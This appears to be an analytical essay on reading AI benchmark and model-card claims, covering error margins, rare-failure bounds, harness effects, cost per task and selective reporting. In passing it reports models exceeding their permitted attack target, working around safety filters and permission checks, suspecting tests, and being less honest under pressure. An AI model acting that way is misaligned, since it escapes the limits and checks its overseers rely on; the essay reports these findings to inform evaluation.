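On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 49.1% to 42.8%. If the test graded each task once, pass or fail, and gave each model different tasks, it would need about 480 tasks per model for the 6.3-point gap to exceed the 95% margin of error.

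Testing both models on the same tasks helps a great deal, because some tasks are easy for everyone and some are hard for everyone. When each model gets its own set, one may happen to draw more of the easy ones. When they share a set, that luck affects both equally and drops out of the difference. In symbols,

Var(difference) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/*n*

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two models' task scores and ρ is the correlation between them. Miller (2024), an Anthropic researcher, reported in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that for leading models on popular tests ρ was between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.5, the margin on the three-point gap falls from 5.6 points to about four.

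A reader can learn more from task-by-task results than from the correlation. The model at 73% solved 15 more of the 500 tasks than the model at 70%. Suppose the two disagree on only 25 tasks, of which the better one solved 20 and the other five. If they were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen about once in 250 tries, so the three-point lead would be convincing. If they instead disagree on 145 tasks, with the better one ahead 80 to 65, a gap that large would happen by chance about one time in four. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only a launch table can't tell which one applies. A developer that copies its rival's score from the rival's announcement may not have the task-by-task results either.

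All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often false. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 231 come from one project, the web framework Django. A model that knows Django well does better on all of them, so the test contains less information than its size suggests. Miller found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error.

Repeated runs do not make up for a small number of tasks. If a model attempts each of 50 tasks ten times, the average very precisely measures its performance on those tasks, but it is still based on only 50 tasks. Repetition shows how consistent the model is and reduces the error that comes from its own variation, but only more tasks reduce the rest of the error.

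### Claims about rare failures

A claim about reliability usually concerns something that seldom happens, and the standard error formula breaks down there. With zero failures it gives a margin of zero, as if 20 clean trials proved perfection. The right calculation asks how high the true failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a clean record. With a failure rate *q*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

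(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A company that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of below 0.1% needs about 3,000. The same reasoning is behind the heating company's 90 clean attempts and the 300,000 summaries that Pieces would have needed. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the 1% claim would take roughly 470 trials.

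After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but how reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of cases tested. Zero in 50 is consistent with a true rate of 6%, and zero in 1,000 with a true rate of 0.3%. At 0.3%, an agent that runs a million such tasks a year could overstep 3,000 times.

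A 3/*n* bound covers only the conditions of the test, so the trials also have to resemble real use. Three hundred small variations on one scenario do not count as 300 independent trials. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security notes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

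Records of actual use are a better kind of evidence because they show the model doing ordinary work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored the company's internal use and found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the monitors covered. That figure includes only the cases the monitors caught, and a rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 cases in ten million responses.

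Some claims that appear to be about reliability are about capability. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts (pass@4). But pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed, is what matters for unattended work. If every attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success, the two published figures imply a pass^4 between about 61% and 74%. OpenAI's choice to report pass@4 makes sense for a security test, but a company that took 99.2% as a measure of dependability would greatly overestimate it.

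### The harness and the machine under it

Two scores can differ for reasons other than chance. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an evaluation pipeline affects the result before the model produces its first token, through details as small as spacing or prompt format.

In 2023, people noticed that Hugging Face's leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA a much lower score on the MMLU exam than the model's own paper did. Hugging Face showed that both tests used the same questions but scored the answers differently, a detail most readers would not think to ask about. One program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, while the other compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. The largest LLaMA scored about 64% by the first method and 49% by the second.

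An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the memory and processing power available to each task. Infrastructure problems, such as the system shutting down a program that briefly needed too much memory, caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate rose by six percentage points from the tightest setting to the loosest.

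Those six points have two sources. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes, and the success rate hardly moved. Beyond that, the agent could solve tasks in ways that were impossible with fewer resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. So the generous setting was a slightly different test, of what the agent can do on a powerful machine. On SWE-bench the effect was smaller, about 1.5 points when the engineers gave the agent five times the memory. They advise readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

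The advice is sound, and it means discounting many of the leads announced at launch, such as GPT-6 Astra's 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE. It also fits Liu and Han's finding that most differences between programming harnesses are due to chance and a few are large. An outsider can't tell which kind a given difference is without seeing the set-up.

### Would anyone accept the work?

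Developers also now report results in units closer to what customers pay for. A coding agent's change can pass every test and still be one that no one wants, because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR saw this in 2025 when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks. The agent's work passed the automated tests about 38% of the time, but none of the changes METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project.

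Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The benchmark grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. The best published score is Fable 5.2's 49.1%. This is much more useful than a score of 80% or 90% on hidden tests, because it reflects a decision that software teams make every day. However, the score doesn't distinguish rejected changes that need five minutes of repair from those that need a complete rewrite.

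Even with a good unit, a company can choose the tasks that flatter its model. The earlier version of FrontierCode had a broad set of tasks and a harder subset called Diamond. In five-run averages that Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June card, Fable 5 scored 46.3% on the broad set and GPT-5.5 scored 25.5%. On Diamond, they scored 29.3% and 5.7%. A marketer could truthfully say that Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.5 or about five times as high, depending on the set.

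*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on work further from programming. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and game design. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, judges accepted the best agent's work on six projects, or 2.5%.

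Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. If the index still has 240 projects, 41.3% is 99 of them, and the margin of error is about six points either way. Fable 5.2's lead over the other two is therefore much larger than that margin, and the rise since 2025 is very large by any method.

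The score's implications for jobs are less clear. The index leaves out work that needs a lot of conversation with the client, and it compares finished products made from complete briefs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index. The trial doesn't conflict with the score, because a freelance project is self-contained, while an employee has to know what colleagues have already tried and what the organisation cares about, which is hard to put in a benchmark's brief.

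The other new unit is cost per task. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told VentureBeat that buyers want to know "the price per task", according to Engadget. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but in Anthropic's card, Opus at maximum effort averaged $12.82 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, while Fable at high effort averaged $6.72 for nearly the same score. Fable at maximum effort cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at Xhigh. A customer who compared only token prices would choose the more expensive model for these tasks, and one who assumed that more effort is always better would pay several times too much.

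These are costs per task attempted, however. Artificial Analysis calculates its figure in the same spirit, dividing what each test costs by the number of tasks in it and then averaging across tests. For Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, the result is $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, against a median of about 13 minutes for comparable models. A buyer pays for failures too. If each attempt costs *a*, a person needs time worth *r* to check it, and a share *p* of attempts is acceptable, then one accepted result costs on average

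(*a* + *r*)/*p*

Suppose Fable at high effort and Opus at maximum effort each produce a change worth merging 45% of the time. Before counting review, an accepted change costs about $15 with Fable and $28 with Opus. If a programmer also spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $126 and $140, so Opus costs only about 11% more. When people review the work, a higher acceptance rate is usually worth more than a cheaper model.

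The same correction makes some improvements look larger. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If the scores are shares of tasks completed, Astra took about 55 minutes per completed task, including time spent on failed ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 114.

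### Longer reports can be selective too

A developer can mislead readers with a 200-page report as well as with a two-page one, because it decides what to test, what to publish and what to put in the first paragraph. Few readers will reach the appendix. The three launches are a fair way to judge how much damage this does.

GPT-4's report was long but left out the details that mattered most. It included some unflattering results, and the table with the bar exam score also placed the model in the bottom 5% on Codeforces programming contests. But the comparison group for the bar exam was misleading. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the claim of a top-tenth score to figures from a February sitting, when many candidates have already failed the exam. He estimated that the score was below the 69th percentile among people who sat the July exam, and around the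 48th among those who passed it. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score, but found problems in the essay grading that put the essay score in doubt.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it compared models on 15 score lines, and the new Claude models led on 13. Anthropic also published the two they lost, one to Google's Carbon and one to Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5.5. Several lines had no score for Carbon, possibly because it was still in limited release and hard to test. Anthropic's choice of tests does not seem to have created the lead, because Artificial Analysis, which chose its own tests, also ranks Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points. Franzen gives Carbon's score on that index as 59. The overall claim holds up, but the size of the lead on any single test, such as FrontierCode, remains doubtful.

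OpenAI's opening paragraph about Astra includes the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, which Engadget repeated. The paragraph omits Astra's 39.0% score on newly published flaws, which came from OpenAI's own test. That result should lower a reader's opinion of the model, but not of its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far worse on the same flaws.

The objection is right about emphasis, but it is a much weaker argument for going back to short reports. Finding the problem in 2023 took an outsider with separate exam data, whereas in 2026 a patient reader could find several of the weaknesses in the developers' own documents, along with results that would not appear in marketing material. The September card, for example, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that one test of its ability to run influence campaigns was inconclusive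 because the test appeared saturated.

Longer cards still don't explain how developers turn test results into decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on dangerous abilities and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. The card describes biology exercises in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of Anthropic's second biological threshold, but wants to know what number would have reached it. A feasibility score of 4 might be enough,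 or it might take an 8. Unless Anthropic names the figure before the next test, readers will be unable to check its decision.
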